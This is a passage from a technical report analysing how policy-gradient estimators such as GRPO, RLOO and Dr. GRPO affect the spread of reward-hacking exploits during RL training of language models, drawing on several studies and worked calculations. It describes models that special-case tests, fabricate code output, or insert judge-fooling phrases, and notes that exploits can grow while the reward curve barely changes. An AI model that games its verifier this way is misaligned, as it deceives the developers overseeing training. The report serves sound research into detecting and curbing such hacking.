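All these functions increase with p, so they are highest at p = 1. Davis and Recht conclude that, for a sufficiently flexible model trained to the global optimum, the choice of function doesn't matter, because each one leads to a model that gives only accepted answers. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to one over hinge loss and logistic loss, which are both standard for training classifiers and give comparable results with enough data.

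For the delivery task, this means that a model that always special-cases the tests and a model that always writes a working planner are both optimal under every estimator in the table. Which one training reaches depends on the path it takes through parameter space. On a single prompt, the estimators' gradients differ only by a positive factor. Multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so with small enough steps all the estimators follow the same path at different speeds.

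The result holds only when rewards are pass/fail and the whole rollout gets one advantage. It does not cover Wang's ALFWorld runs, which used graded rewards and in which dividing by the standard deviation led to a collapse. It also does not cover PPO with λ below 1, because an inaccurate critic can then change the direction of the expected update.

### How long a rare exploit takes to spread

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to turn these weights into growth times. Its model can produce only two kinds of output, and a single logit z sets the odds between them. Suppose the verifier always accepts one kind, an exploit with probability p, and always rejects the other, a failure.

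The expected update raises the logit at a rate of η κ(p) · p(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. A small change in the logit changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. Together these give the law of motion:

dp/dt = η · κ(p) · [p(1 − p)]²

For GRPO with an unlimited group size, κ(p) cancels part of the square, leaving η · [p(1 − p)]^1.5. Rad and colleagues derive the law for the probability of a wrong answer under GRPO, but the same derivation works for any weight and for the probability of an accepted exploit.

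In this model, a rare exploit grows slowly because the policy seldom samples it and because a given change in its logit barely changes its probability when that probability is small. Under an estimator with a constant weight, an exploit that is twice as common therefore grows about four times as fast.

The times below were calculated for this report by integrating the formula, and are not results from Rad and colleagues. The exploit initially appears in one attempt in 1,000, and the task has no honest solution. Time is measured as the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

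| Estimator | From 0.001 to 0.01 | From 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, G = 8 | 1,034 | 1,158 |
| RLOO, or PPO with λ = 1 | 905 | 1,013 |
| REINFORCE++, batch standard deviation 0.5 | 452 | 506 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 343 | 387 |
| GRPO, unlimited group | 43 | 63 |

The exploit takes over in every row. With groups of eight, it does so about three times as fast under GRPO as under Dr. GRPO. But the exploit spends about 89% of that time growing from 0.1% to 1%, and GRPO's weight is almost constant over this range. RLOO with 2.6 times the learning rate would therefore produce nearly the same curve as GRPO.

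With groups of eight, the starting rate matters more than the choice of estimator. If the exploit starts at one attempt in 10,000, the time for its rate to reach one half rises to about 10,000 under RLOO and 3,800 under GRPO. Making the exploit ten times rarer delays it about tenfold, while switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO delays it threefold. GRPO with an unlimited group size is an exception. There, an exploit that is ten times rarer takes only about three times as long, because GRPO gives it more weight the rarer it is.

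A real model has far more than two outputs. Rad and colleagues also analyse a version with one logit for each type of output, which doubles the speed when there are two types. If the failures are of many different types, the speed falls towards the original value. An exploit with ten equally common variants initially spreads about a tenth as fast as one with a single variant. These factors change the times in the table a great deal, but they apply equally to every estimator. Clipping does not change the expected growth as long as each step is small compared with the clipping limit.

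Training with a penalty for drift from the starting model is an exception. Rad and colleagues show that the exploit's probability then settles at an intermediate value where the rewards and the penalty balance. That value depends on the prompt weight, so the estimator affects both where the probability settles and how fast it gets there.

The two-output model gives a rough size for this effect. With a penalty coefficient of 0.2, an exploit that starts at a probability of 0.001 settles at about 13% under RLOO and above 99% under GRPO with groups of eight. Keeping it below 50% requires a coefficient of about 0.15 under RLOO and about 0.27 under GRPO. The sceptic can reply that a developer could raise GRPO's coefficient. Both coefficients are also well above the 0.04 used in the refusal experiment, and at 0.04 the exploit takes over under both estimators.

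### Why rewards cannot single out honest solutions

If honest solutions can also pass, an exploit has to compete with them. Moya and colleagues work out when it gains ground, assuming that training follows the exact gradient of the average pass rate. They divide outputs into exploits (H), honest solutions (G) and rejected outputs (N), and write s_H, s_G and s_N for the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of each. If q is the exploits' share of accepted outputs, q grows exactly when

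(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q because exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. The first term, leakage, can have either sign, and is positive when the change that favours honest solutions over failures also favours exploits over honest solutions. On the delivery task, learning to read the visible tests more closely might help with both honest and special-cased programs, but more with the special-cased ones. Learning more about route planning would probably help more with the honest ones.

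On a single prompt, changing the estimator multiplies both terms by the same positive weight. This changes how fast q moves but not its direction.

In the simplest case, with a separate logit for each of the three groups, the exploit's share grows only if exploits are already more common than honest solutions. In the same case, the probability of a very rare exploit rises while the honest pass rate is below one half and falls once the rate is above one half. For example, if the model solves a task honestly 20% of the time, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would become more common at first, then less common once the model solved the task honestly more than half the time. This turning point is the same for all the estimators with a positive prompt weight.

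Real models don't have separate logits for honest work and cheating, so the threshold of one half is only illustrative. In simulations with several prompts and shared parameters, Moya and colleagues started with a pass rate of two-thirds and varied the share of accepted responses that were exploits. Correctness rose throughout when the share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. Changing only the features of the rejected responses also changed whether correctness fell. The training rule was the same every time, so these differences came from the starting mix and how the outputs were related.

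Could a cleverer training rule do better? Moya and colleagues prove that none can guarantee it from the verifier's feedback alone. The guarantee they have in mind is that exploits become less likely while honest solutions do not. Their proof compares two possible worlds:

1. In the first world, working planners are correct and special-cased programs are exploits. In the second, the labels are the other way round.
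2. The verifier accepts both kinds of program in both worlds, so the prompts, outputs and rewards are identical.
3. A training rule that uses only this record makes the same updates in both worlds.
4. In the first world, the guarantee requires special-casing to fall without planners falling. In the second, it requires planners to fall without special-casing falling. No update can do both.

The second world sounds absurd for the delivery task only because a human reader knows what a route planner should do. The rewards do not contain that knowledge. Neither more data from the same verifier nor randomizing the training rule would help.

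Every estimator compared here, including PPO with its critic, uses only verifier feedback, so the proof covers all of them. It also covers a penalty for drift from the starting model, because the penalty depends only on the current and starting models.

The proof shows that changing the estimator isn't guaranteed to slow the growth of exploits, but it might do so on a particular task. Dr. GRPO, for example, might help where exploits are concentrated on hard prompts, though the developer would need evidence other than the rewards to know that they are.

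Moya and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of the estimator from that of information. They had a Qwen model with half a billion parameters replace the digits in a sequence according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was an exploit. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers.

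After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Exploits made up 97.8% of accepted answers. The exploit was common from the start, so we can learn little from this experiment about how a rare exploit starts to become common. But it shows that once correct answers and exploits are both common, rewarding them equally can almost eliminate the correct answers.

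The researchers then added a correction based on audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. The correction lowers the probability of the exploits that the audits find, after removing any part of that change that would alter how fast the overall pass rate grows. At that moment, any probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct answers. The share of correct test answers was 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and still 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

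Both sets of runs used GRPO, so the difference between 2% and 97% came from the extra information. This strongly supports the third premise, at least on a small artificial task. However, the method requires a lot of labelling. Once the model passes almost every time, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers means labelling nearly a quarter of all rollouts. The labels in this experiment were also always right.

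### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Rad and colleagues make a more optimistic claim about imperfect verifiers, but the sceptical argument doesn't depend on it. They summarize a verifier by one number, J, which is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative, so noise that leaves J positive only slows learning. Dropping the division by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign of J.

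They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the results of the tests at random. The model initially solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. After 1,410 steps of GRPO, the results were:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
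| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction near zero is striking. The claim that all positive values lead to the same final accuracy is less well supported, because the runs stopped while the scores were still far apart, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge.

Random flips are also a poor model of an exploit. On the delivery task, the verifier accepts every working planner and initially about one wrong program in 1,000, so J starts at about 0.999. As special-casing spreads, the share of wrong programs that pass rises towards 1. J falls towards 0 but never becomes negative, because working planners always pass. The theory predicts that wrong programs die out while J is positive, but here they take over. The theory allows error rates to change during training, but it assumes that at any moment all wrong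 answers to a prompt are equally likely to pass, so the reward doesn't favour one wrong answer over another.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained two base models on sums of decimal numbers, using DAPO and a verifier that they modified to accept certain wrong answers. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on new problems after 500 steps:

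| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Qwen, 1.7B (%) | OLMo, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of them, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Those within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Performance suffered little when the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but it collapsed when the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", although the verifier made few such errors at the start. The model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model could add it to a correct solution, and accuracy plateaued instead of collapsing. Egashira and colleagues conclude that J and the initial error rates cannot predict these outcomes.

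This is a serious objection to using J to judge a verifier, but it doesn't refute the claim about estimators. The researchers repeated the experiment with Dr. GRPO and with SAPO (Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization), another GRPO variant, and found broadly the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses. Removing the per-group standard deviation did not prevent the "python" collapse. One small discrepancy was that when the verifier accepted near misses, accuracy under Dr. GRPO held steady until about step 200 and then began to fall slightly. They did not test RLOO, REINFORCE++ or PPO.

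Some exploits in these experiments faded, which the two-output model would not predict. Egashira and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several three-word trigger phrases. The phrase "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of the starting model's responses, and those responses were less accurate than average. Training made the phrase rarer, and the final accuracy was about 89%. "Reason step by" was also associated with wrong answers but appeared in 12.8% of responses. Rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%, because the model learned to repeat the prompt.

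The contrast fits the idea that an exploit competes with honest solutions. The models could learn to add decimals, and correct answers without the phrase earned the same reward as wrong answers with it. Under those conditions, an exploit that starts out much rarer than honest solutions can lose to them. This is less likely in the delivery task, where working planners are a hundred times rarer than special-cased programs. The experiment also doesn't show what happens at very low starting rates, because even a phrase in 5.9% of responses is far more common than a one-in-1,000 exploit.

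The interventions that changed the outcome altered the rewards. When "python" earned a false pass only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting it. Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten largely rescued the runs that would otherwise have plateaued, but the "python" runs needed it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger word but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

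### Small steps and average updates

The mathematical results describe average updates, but a real run depends on which rollouts the model samples. On the delivery task, the first exploit takes about 125 groups to appear, and no estimator can change that wait while the model is unchanged. If a run visits each prompt only twice, the chance of seeing the exploit on any one prompt is about 1.6%, so the smooth growth in the calculation is realistic only if many prompts allow much the same exploit.

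Noise can also affect the speed. An exploit grows faster as it becomes more common, so a run that samples it early gets a lasting head start. Two estimators with the same expected update but different amounts of noise could therefore differ in when the exploit typically takes off. PPO with a poor critic and RLOO may be such a pair, but the growth-time calculation leaves out noise and so gives the same result for both.

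Large steps are a bigger problem for the argument. Moya and colleagues found that finite steps stayed close to the idealized path in their simulations, with discrepancies of around 0.01 at the highest learning rate, but those simulations used exact gradients. In the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen, some planted wrong answers shrank at low learning rates but grew at the highest ones. If larger steps can make a shrinking answer grow, an estimator that enlarges the steps might have the same effect. A developer could probably undo that effect by lowering the learning rate, so the result counts against the claim that estimators change only the speed, but not against the weaker claim that any effect of changing the estimator could also be produced by changing the learning rate.

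Moya and colleagues also assume that the verifier stays the same during the run. If a developer adds hidden tests halfway through, an exploit that was slow to start may lose its reward before it becomes common.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from one prompt to many. The estimators follow the same path only when a single prompt determines the update. GRPO weights prompts differently from the other estimators, and when prompts share parameters, this can change the direction of the combined update.

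## Whether weighting prompts differently can change the outcome

When prompts share parameters, an update that makes special-casing more likely on one coding task probably makes it more likely on others too, including tasks where honest work passes more often. The exploit then gains on some prompts and loses on others, so GRPO's prompt weights could cause an exploit to grow when it would shrink under the other estimators.

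### A habit shared by all prompts

A hypothetical case shows that this can happen. Suppose a single parameter sets the exploit rate, e, which is the share of attempts that use the exploit, and that e is the same on every prompt. The exploit passes 60% of the time, perhaps because the model often mistypes an expected output. Honest attempts pass 90% of the time on easy prompts, which make up 68% of the training set, and never pass on hard ones. The pass rates are then:

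- Easy prompts: 0.9(1 − e) + 0.6e = 0.9 − 0.3e
- Hard prompts: 0.6e

More exploiting lowers the first pass rate and raises the second. Up to a positive factor that all estimators share, the expected push on the exploit rate is

0.32 × 0.6 × κ(hard) − 0.68 × 0.3 × κ(easy) = 0.192 κ(hard) − 0.204 κ(easy)

where κ is the prompt weight. At e = 0.01, the pass rates are 0.897 on easy prompts and 0.006 on hard ones, which gives these results:

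| Estimator | Weight, hard | Weight, easy | Net push | Exploit rate ends near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, or PPO with λ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.012 | 0% |
| Dr. GRPO, G = 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.011 | 0% |
| REINFORCE++, batch mean | 2.05 | 2.05 | −0.025 | 0% |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 2.62 | 2.32 | +0.030 | 15% |
| GRPO, unlimited group | 12.9 | 3.29 | +1.8 | 25% |

The model's overall pass rate would be slightly lower if it always exploited (60.0%) than if it never did (61.2%). RLOO maximizes this average, so it slowly removes the exploit. GRPO with groups of eight gives the hard prompts about 13% more weight than the easy ones, and 6% more is enough to favor the exploit.

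The growth stops at about 15% because GRPO's extra weight shrinks as the hard prompts become easier. By then, honest solutions have fallen from 61% of all rollouts to 52%. The overall pass rate has moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a developer watching the reward curve would see almost no change.

In this case, the choice of estimator determines whether the exploit survives. Changing the learning rate can't make RLOO behave like GRPO here, because it doesn't change whether the update raises or lowers the exploit's probability.

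### How close the balance must be

In this example, with groups of eight and e = 0.01, the exploit grows under GRPO and shrinks under RLOO only if easy prompts make up between 66.7% and 69.3% of the training set. Below that range, the exploit grows under every estimator in the table. Above it, the exploit shrinks under all of them except GRPO with larger groups, for which the upper limit rises to about 82% with groups of 64 and 89% with groups of unlimited size.

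GRPO can reverse RLOO's direction only if the ratio of the larger to the smaller of RLOO's upward and downward pushes is below the ratio of GRPO's largest to smallest prompt weight. That weight ratio is about 1.4 for groups of eight and about 4 for groups of 64.

The reversal can also go the other way. Suppose honest attempts pass 99% of the time on 18% of the prompts and 50% of the time on the rest, while the exploit still passes 60% of the time. RLOO's net push toward the exploit is then +0.012, while GRPO's is −0.030 because GRPO gives extra weight to the nearly solved prompts, where the exploit does worse than honest work.

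Two changes to the example remove the disagreement. One is to make the exploit always pass, as special-casing does on the delivery task. More exploiting then raises the pass rate on every prompt where honest work sometimes fails, so the exploit grows under any set of positive weights.

The other is to let the model's exploit rate differ between hard and easy prompts. Under every estimator in the table, the exploit then disappears on easy prompts, where it passes less often than honest solutions, and becomes dominant on hard prompts, where nothing else passes. The model ends up using the exploit on 32% of prompts but loses no honest solutions, because it had none on the hard prompts.

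### Whether real prompts pull against each other

In real models, cheating seems to fall between a single habit shared across prompts and a separate choice for each one. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating learned in reinforcement learning carried over to coding benchmarks outside the training task. Among LeetCode programs that passed the visible tests, 14% of one Qwen model's were cheating, as were 10% for each of two others. These rates were lower than on HumanEval, an easier benchmark. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones, though only nine were ambiguous. Cheating also generally fell as models solved more problems, but the researchers could not rule out that it had only moved to harder tasks, as it would with the model that recognizes hard prompts.

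Lyu and colleagues sorted maths problems into a hard pool, where 17% of the original model's answers were correct, and an easy pool, where 76% were. They ran 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in the pool. In seven pairs, an exploit grew rapidly on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalization, which gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard prompts. Most of the difference would probably remain without it. If the judge accepted 17% of a hard group and 76% of an easy one, an accepted exploit's advantage would be 4.0 times as large on the hard prompt under GRPO and 3.5 times as large under Dr. GRPO. They also give a simpler explanation, that a pattern gains on average when the judge accepts it more often than the rest of its group. A string that passes 63% of the time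 therefore gains on the hard pool, where honest answers pass less often, and loses on the easy pool, where they pass more often, whichever estimator the developer uses. All these runs used GRPO, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The clearest evidence that reweighting prompts can reverse an update comes from work on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Training for pass@k multiplies each prompt's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), which favours hard prompts. On any single prompt this changes only the speed. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show how the average over prompts can still point the wrong way. They define a prompt's agreement score, a, as the inner product of its own pass-rate gradient and the average gradient, g. A positive score means that learning the prompt helps the average.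 If w is the prompt's weight, then

(weighted update) · g = mean(w) × |g|² + cov(w, a)

The first term is never negative, so the weighted update lowers the average pass rate only when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh that term. This means the heavily weighted prompts are mostly those whose own updates oppose the average update. The identity holds for any prompt weights, including GRPO's.

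Barakat and colleagues measured these scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition maths, using 86 hard problems and 464 easy ones and leaving out those of medium difficulty. The hard problems tended to have negative scores and the easy ones positive scores, so improving on the hard problems tended to make the model worse on average.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for pass@8, in five runs of 500 steps. On held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while first-attempt accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine similarity between the two objectives' gradients fell from +0.03 to −0.25 during training.

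This is good evidence that prompts interfere with one another, but weak evidence about GRPO, which weights prompts much more evenly. In the hypothetical case above, pass@8 training would give a hard prompt nearly eight million times the weight of an easy one, while GRPO would give it 1.13 times the weight. Barakat and colleagues also measured correct answers, not whether an exploit grew.

### When the exploit and an honest solution both pass

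On many prompts, the exploit has to compete with honest solutions that earn the same reward. Rad and colleagues model this by sorting a model's outputs into modes, or recurring ways of answering, each with its own logit. If yᵢ is mode i's share of the accepted outputs, its share changes at the rate

dyᵢ/dt = c · yᵢ · (yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²)

The factor c is positive and contains the estimator's prompt weight, so the choice of estimator again affects only the speed. With one exploit mode and one honest mode, whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate, as in the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analysed.

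Suppose a model solves a task honestly half the time and exploits it once in 1,000 attempts, with its failures spread over many modes. When the honest rate reaches 90%, the exploit rate has fallen to about one in 5,000. On the delivery task, the exploit starts out more common, so the planners lose out to it.

The model treats each mode as separate, so an exploit can displace honest solutions even when they are more common overall. Suppose 3% of attempts use one exploit, while 5% are honest solutions spread equally over ten modes. The exploit then makes up 37.5% of the accepted outputs and each honest mode 6.25%. The threshold for growth, Σⱼ yⱼ², is about 18%, so the exploit grows and all ten honest modes shrink. A real model's honest solutions share code and reasoning, which should make them less separate than the example assumes. But an exploit consisting of five if-statements probably varies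 less than an honest route planner, which helps the exploit grow.

The starting rates matter less if the verifier accepts one mode more often. Lyu and colleagues seeded pairs of exploits into their starting models. In four runs, the more common exploit took off first, although the judge accepted the other more often. In three of those runs, the exploit accepted more often took off 10 to 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. In the fourth, the exploit accepted more often had already disappeared from the model's outputs and could not recover. An honest solution might likewise overtake an exploit if it passes more reliably and the model still samples it.

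The form of the update also matters. Rad and colleagues describe a version that limits the KL divergence from the previous step's model, instead of taking a plain gradient step on the logits. Two accepted modes have the same advantage, so under this rule the ratio of their probabilities never changes. In the example with one exploit per 1,000 attempts, the exploit's frequency would roughly double as the pass rate approached 100%, whereas the plain update would nearly eliminate the exploit. This difference comes from how the algorithm turns advantages into new probabilities, and it is much larger than any difference between estimators on a single prompt.

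All of this describes average behaviour. With finite groups, the shares also change by chance, an effect Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift. The typical size of these fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. An estimator with noisier updates could lose a rare mode, whether an exploit or an honest solution, that the average update would have kept.

### Why GRPO neglects rare correct answers

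GRPO gives its largest advantage to a success that is the only one in its group, yet several researchers complain that it neglects rare correct answers. This can happen when common and rare solutions to the same prompt both pass. They get equal advantages, but the common ones appear far more often and so are reinforced more.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, observed this in formal theorem proving, where software checks every step of a proof. They sampled 32 proofs per theorem and ranked the correct ones by their probability under the starting model. After GRPO training, the common proofs had usually become more likely, but the rarest correct ones almost never had. The trained model did better than the starting model with up to 16 attempts, but worse with hundreds.

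He et al. think the optimizer makes GRPO favour common proofs, since the objective itself doesn't. Rad et al.'s equation suggests another cause, that common modes grow faster and take probability from rare ones. Under either explanation, switching from GRPO to RLOO would not obviously help.

The remedy reduces the reward of a correct proof by up to 25%, with the largest reduction for the most probable proof in the group. With this change and two passes over each batch, the model solved 8,065 of 9,600 training problems, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO. The new run also used a stronger drift penalty, but that penalty alone did not improve results much on held-out theorems.

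Theorem proving has an essentially perfect verifier, so these rare proofs were honest. With a flawed verifier, the same bonus would go to rare exploits. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass. Three are honest solutions and the most probable in the group, and the fourth is an exploit and the least probable. Ordinary GRPO gives all four an advantage of +1. With the adjusted reward, the exploit gets about +1.33 and the most probable honest solution about +0.80. This rule uses the model's own probabilities as well as the verifier's results, so it can change which solution wins on a single prompt, and here it would favour the exploit.

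Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, focus on sampling. They calculate how often a group contains both successes and failures, and so produces an update, but includes no member of a rare set of accepted outputs. If μ is the pass rate, τ the probability of the rare set and N the group size, the probability is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For the task where the model produces honest solutions 50% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight produce an update but contain no exploit. These groups reinforce their honest solutions, and the exploit loses probability to them. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare output, so the risk to rare solutions is greatest at intermediate group sizes.

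Their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model roughly follow this pattern. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks:

| Training | Group size | One attempt (%) | 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

F-GRPO multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − k/N)^γ, where k is the number of accepted rollouts among the group's N rollouts and γ is usually 0.5. This weakens updates on prompts that the model already solves often. The factor depends only on which rollouts the verifier accepts, so by Davis and Recht's result it can't change the expected direction of the update on a single prompt.

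The control run with a lower learning rate recovered about five of the six points that F-GRPO gained on maths at 256 attempts, which suggests that much of that gain came from smaller updates. On benchmarks outside the training domain, however, it recovered only 2.0 of 7.4 points, so the weighting probably mattered there.

A maze experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence for an effect across prompts. Each maze had only one correct answer, so the model could not lose one solution by favouring another on the same prompt. F-GRPO still raised first-attempt accuracy at every group size. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 76% under GRPO and from 74% to 94% under F-GRPO.

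The same weighting would also reinforce an exploit more strongly on hard prompts. With γ = 0.5 and groups of eight, F-GRPO gives the only success in a group 3.5 times the advantage of a success in a group where half the responses succeed, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO.

### Deliberately unequal weights

If GRPO's mild preference for hard prompts can change the outcome, a much stronger preference should show the effect more clearly. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tested several such weightings in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. One, Linear-R, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by that mean instead of the standard deviation. A single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +15, and every rollout in an all-failed group gets −1.

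Heckel and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on number puzzles, starting from a success rate of about 2.5%. All the methods reached about 74% after 150 to 200 steps. RLOO and GRPO then levelled off, while Linear-R and a similar method continued to about 80%. Many hard puzzles remained when the methods diverged, and the researchers think the stronger weights let the model keep learning from them. Three separate Linear-R runs gave similar results.

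The gap doesn't look like just a difference in speed, because the methods had progressed at a similar pace until then. But we can't tell whether RLOO and GRPO would have caught up in a longer run. The advantage disappeared when training began with more capable models. On two sets of maths problems where the models started with success rates of roughly 30% to 40%, the weightings made no notable difference.

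RLOO and GRPO performed about equally in the puzzle experiment and on both sets of maths problems, as their similar weights would lead us to expect. This result is more relevant to choosing among the usual estimators. However, none of these experiments involved an exploit, and the two methods could have reached equal accuracy with different solutions.

Heckel and colleagues also ask which weighting raises a pass rate fastest. In their model, the pass rate ρ grows in proportion to ρ(1 − ρ)ω(ρ), where ω is the prompt weight, and the total weight between the starting rate and the target is fixed. The time to reach the target is the integral of 1/[ρ(1 − ρ)ω(ρ)]. It is shortest when the weight is proportional to 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is GRPO's weight when group size is unlimited. If we count the rollouts needed to find a rare success instead of updates, the best weight is proportional to 1/(ρ√(1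 − ρ)), which favours hard prompts much more. On a prompt where only an exploit passes, these weights also spread the exploit fastest.

Linear-R's strong weights can greatly change the outcome when prompts share a habit. In the hypothetical case with 68% easy prompts and groups of eight, it gives hard prompts about seven times the weight of easy ones. The exploit then grows from 1% to about 96% of attempts, compared with 15% under GRPO and none under RLOO. Linear-R's outcome also differs from RLOO's over a much wider range of training sets, up to those with about 93% easy prompts.

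### A rare exploit beside common honest solutions

When a model already solves a task honestly half the time, an exploit that appears in one in 1,000 attempts at that task is unlikely to displace the honest solutions under any of the usual estimators. The larger risk comes from prompts the model can't solve honestly, where the exploit is the only way to pass. If the exploit becomes common on those prompts, it can spread to the task the model could already solve.

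Late in training, competition from honest solutions may not keep the exploit from spreading. While the model still fails often, updates on the easier task raise the honest solution much faster than the exploit. Once nearly every attempt passes, every attempt in most groups gets the same reward, so the task barely changes how common either solution is. Updates from harder prompts can then make the exploit more common on the easier task without any loss of reward. A small difference in prompt weights could affect how soon this happens.

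Changing the training set may be more effective than changing the estimator. In the hypothetical case, removing a tenth of the hard prompts raises the easy share from 68% to just over 70%, and the exploit then shrinks under GRPO with groups of eight as well. However, the developer first has to find the prompts that the model never solves honestly, and an exploit that passes makes such a prompt look partly solved.

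## Exploit growth in actual runs and the value of a slower start

An estimator can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it and the verifier has accepted it, so discovery depends mainly on the model and the verifier. The choice of estimator affects amplification, meaning how much each accepted exploit raises the chance of the next one.

### Which exploit takes off first

Lyu and colleagues summarize discovery in one number, exposure. It is the number of rewarded copies of an exploit to expect in a training step at the start of a run:

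exposure = rollouts per step × exploit rate × acceptance rate

In one of their models, 2.13% of responses merely claimed that an advanced analysis had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. With 256 rollouts per step, the exposure was 3.3 accepted responses per step. Another trick fooled the judge 90% of the time but appeared in only 0.59% of responses, so its exposure was 1.4. The claim of advanced analysis was the first to grow rapidly, at step 60.

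None of the three factors involves advantages, so an exploit's initial exposure is the same under every estimator.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea in 36 GRPO runs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and seven judges. In 33 of the runs, they first seeded the model with 14 tricks to make them more common, by fine-tuning it on examples in which each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the total. They rotated these percentages among the tricks so that a trick's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled the judge. An exploit rapidly became more common in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the other 15 runs, which used easy problems or an unseeded model.

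The trick with the highest exposure took off first in all 12 cases. The trick that the judge accepted most often took off first in only six, and the most frequent trick in two. The trick with the highest exposure also took off first in all six later runs with just two planted tricks, and in three of four runs in which the researchers blocked one trick. However, the acceptance rate alone was nearly as good as exposure at predicting which tricks would take off at all.

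The take-off step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted formula puts take-off near step 140 for an exposure of 2 and near step 70 for an exposure of 4. The growth-time calculation for a rare exploit gives the same inverse relation for all the estimators with groups of eight, so switching estimators would probably multiply all the take-off times by a similar factor without changing their order.

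That factor is hard to predict. The winning tricks were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they took off. If the judge accepts a fifth of a group, an accepted exploit gets an advantage of 1.87 under GRPO and 0.80 under Dr. GRPO, so Dr. GRPO might need about 2.3 times as many rewards. An optimizer such as Adam could cancel much of the difference. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, because all their runs divided advantages by the group's standard deviation.

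### A trick that spread and errors that did not

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied an exploit that was already common. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems. If a response defined its own test function, the grader ran it. In a single run, they started from a checkpoint at which 24.2% of rollouts were exploits and trained for 40 more steps. The rate averaged 53.4% over the last ten steps.

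The habit was more common than that figure. By then, 98% of responses defined their own tests, but many of these programs also passed the real tests and so did not count as exploits. The habit also grew on problems outside the training set that the starting model had always solved. After training with random audits, which failed to stop the exploit, the share of responses to these problems that defined their own tests had risen from 15% to 99%. The trick gained the model almost nothing there, since 97% of the responses were still correct, so it had presumably spread from harder problems through shared parameters.

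Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found no such growth when the verifier's errors were ordinary gaps in a test suite. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Five runs used the benchmark's original tests, about three per task. Another five used about 105 extra tests per task instead, with the same prompts, seeds and settings. Each run lasted 400 steps.

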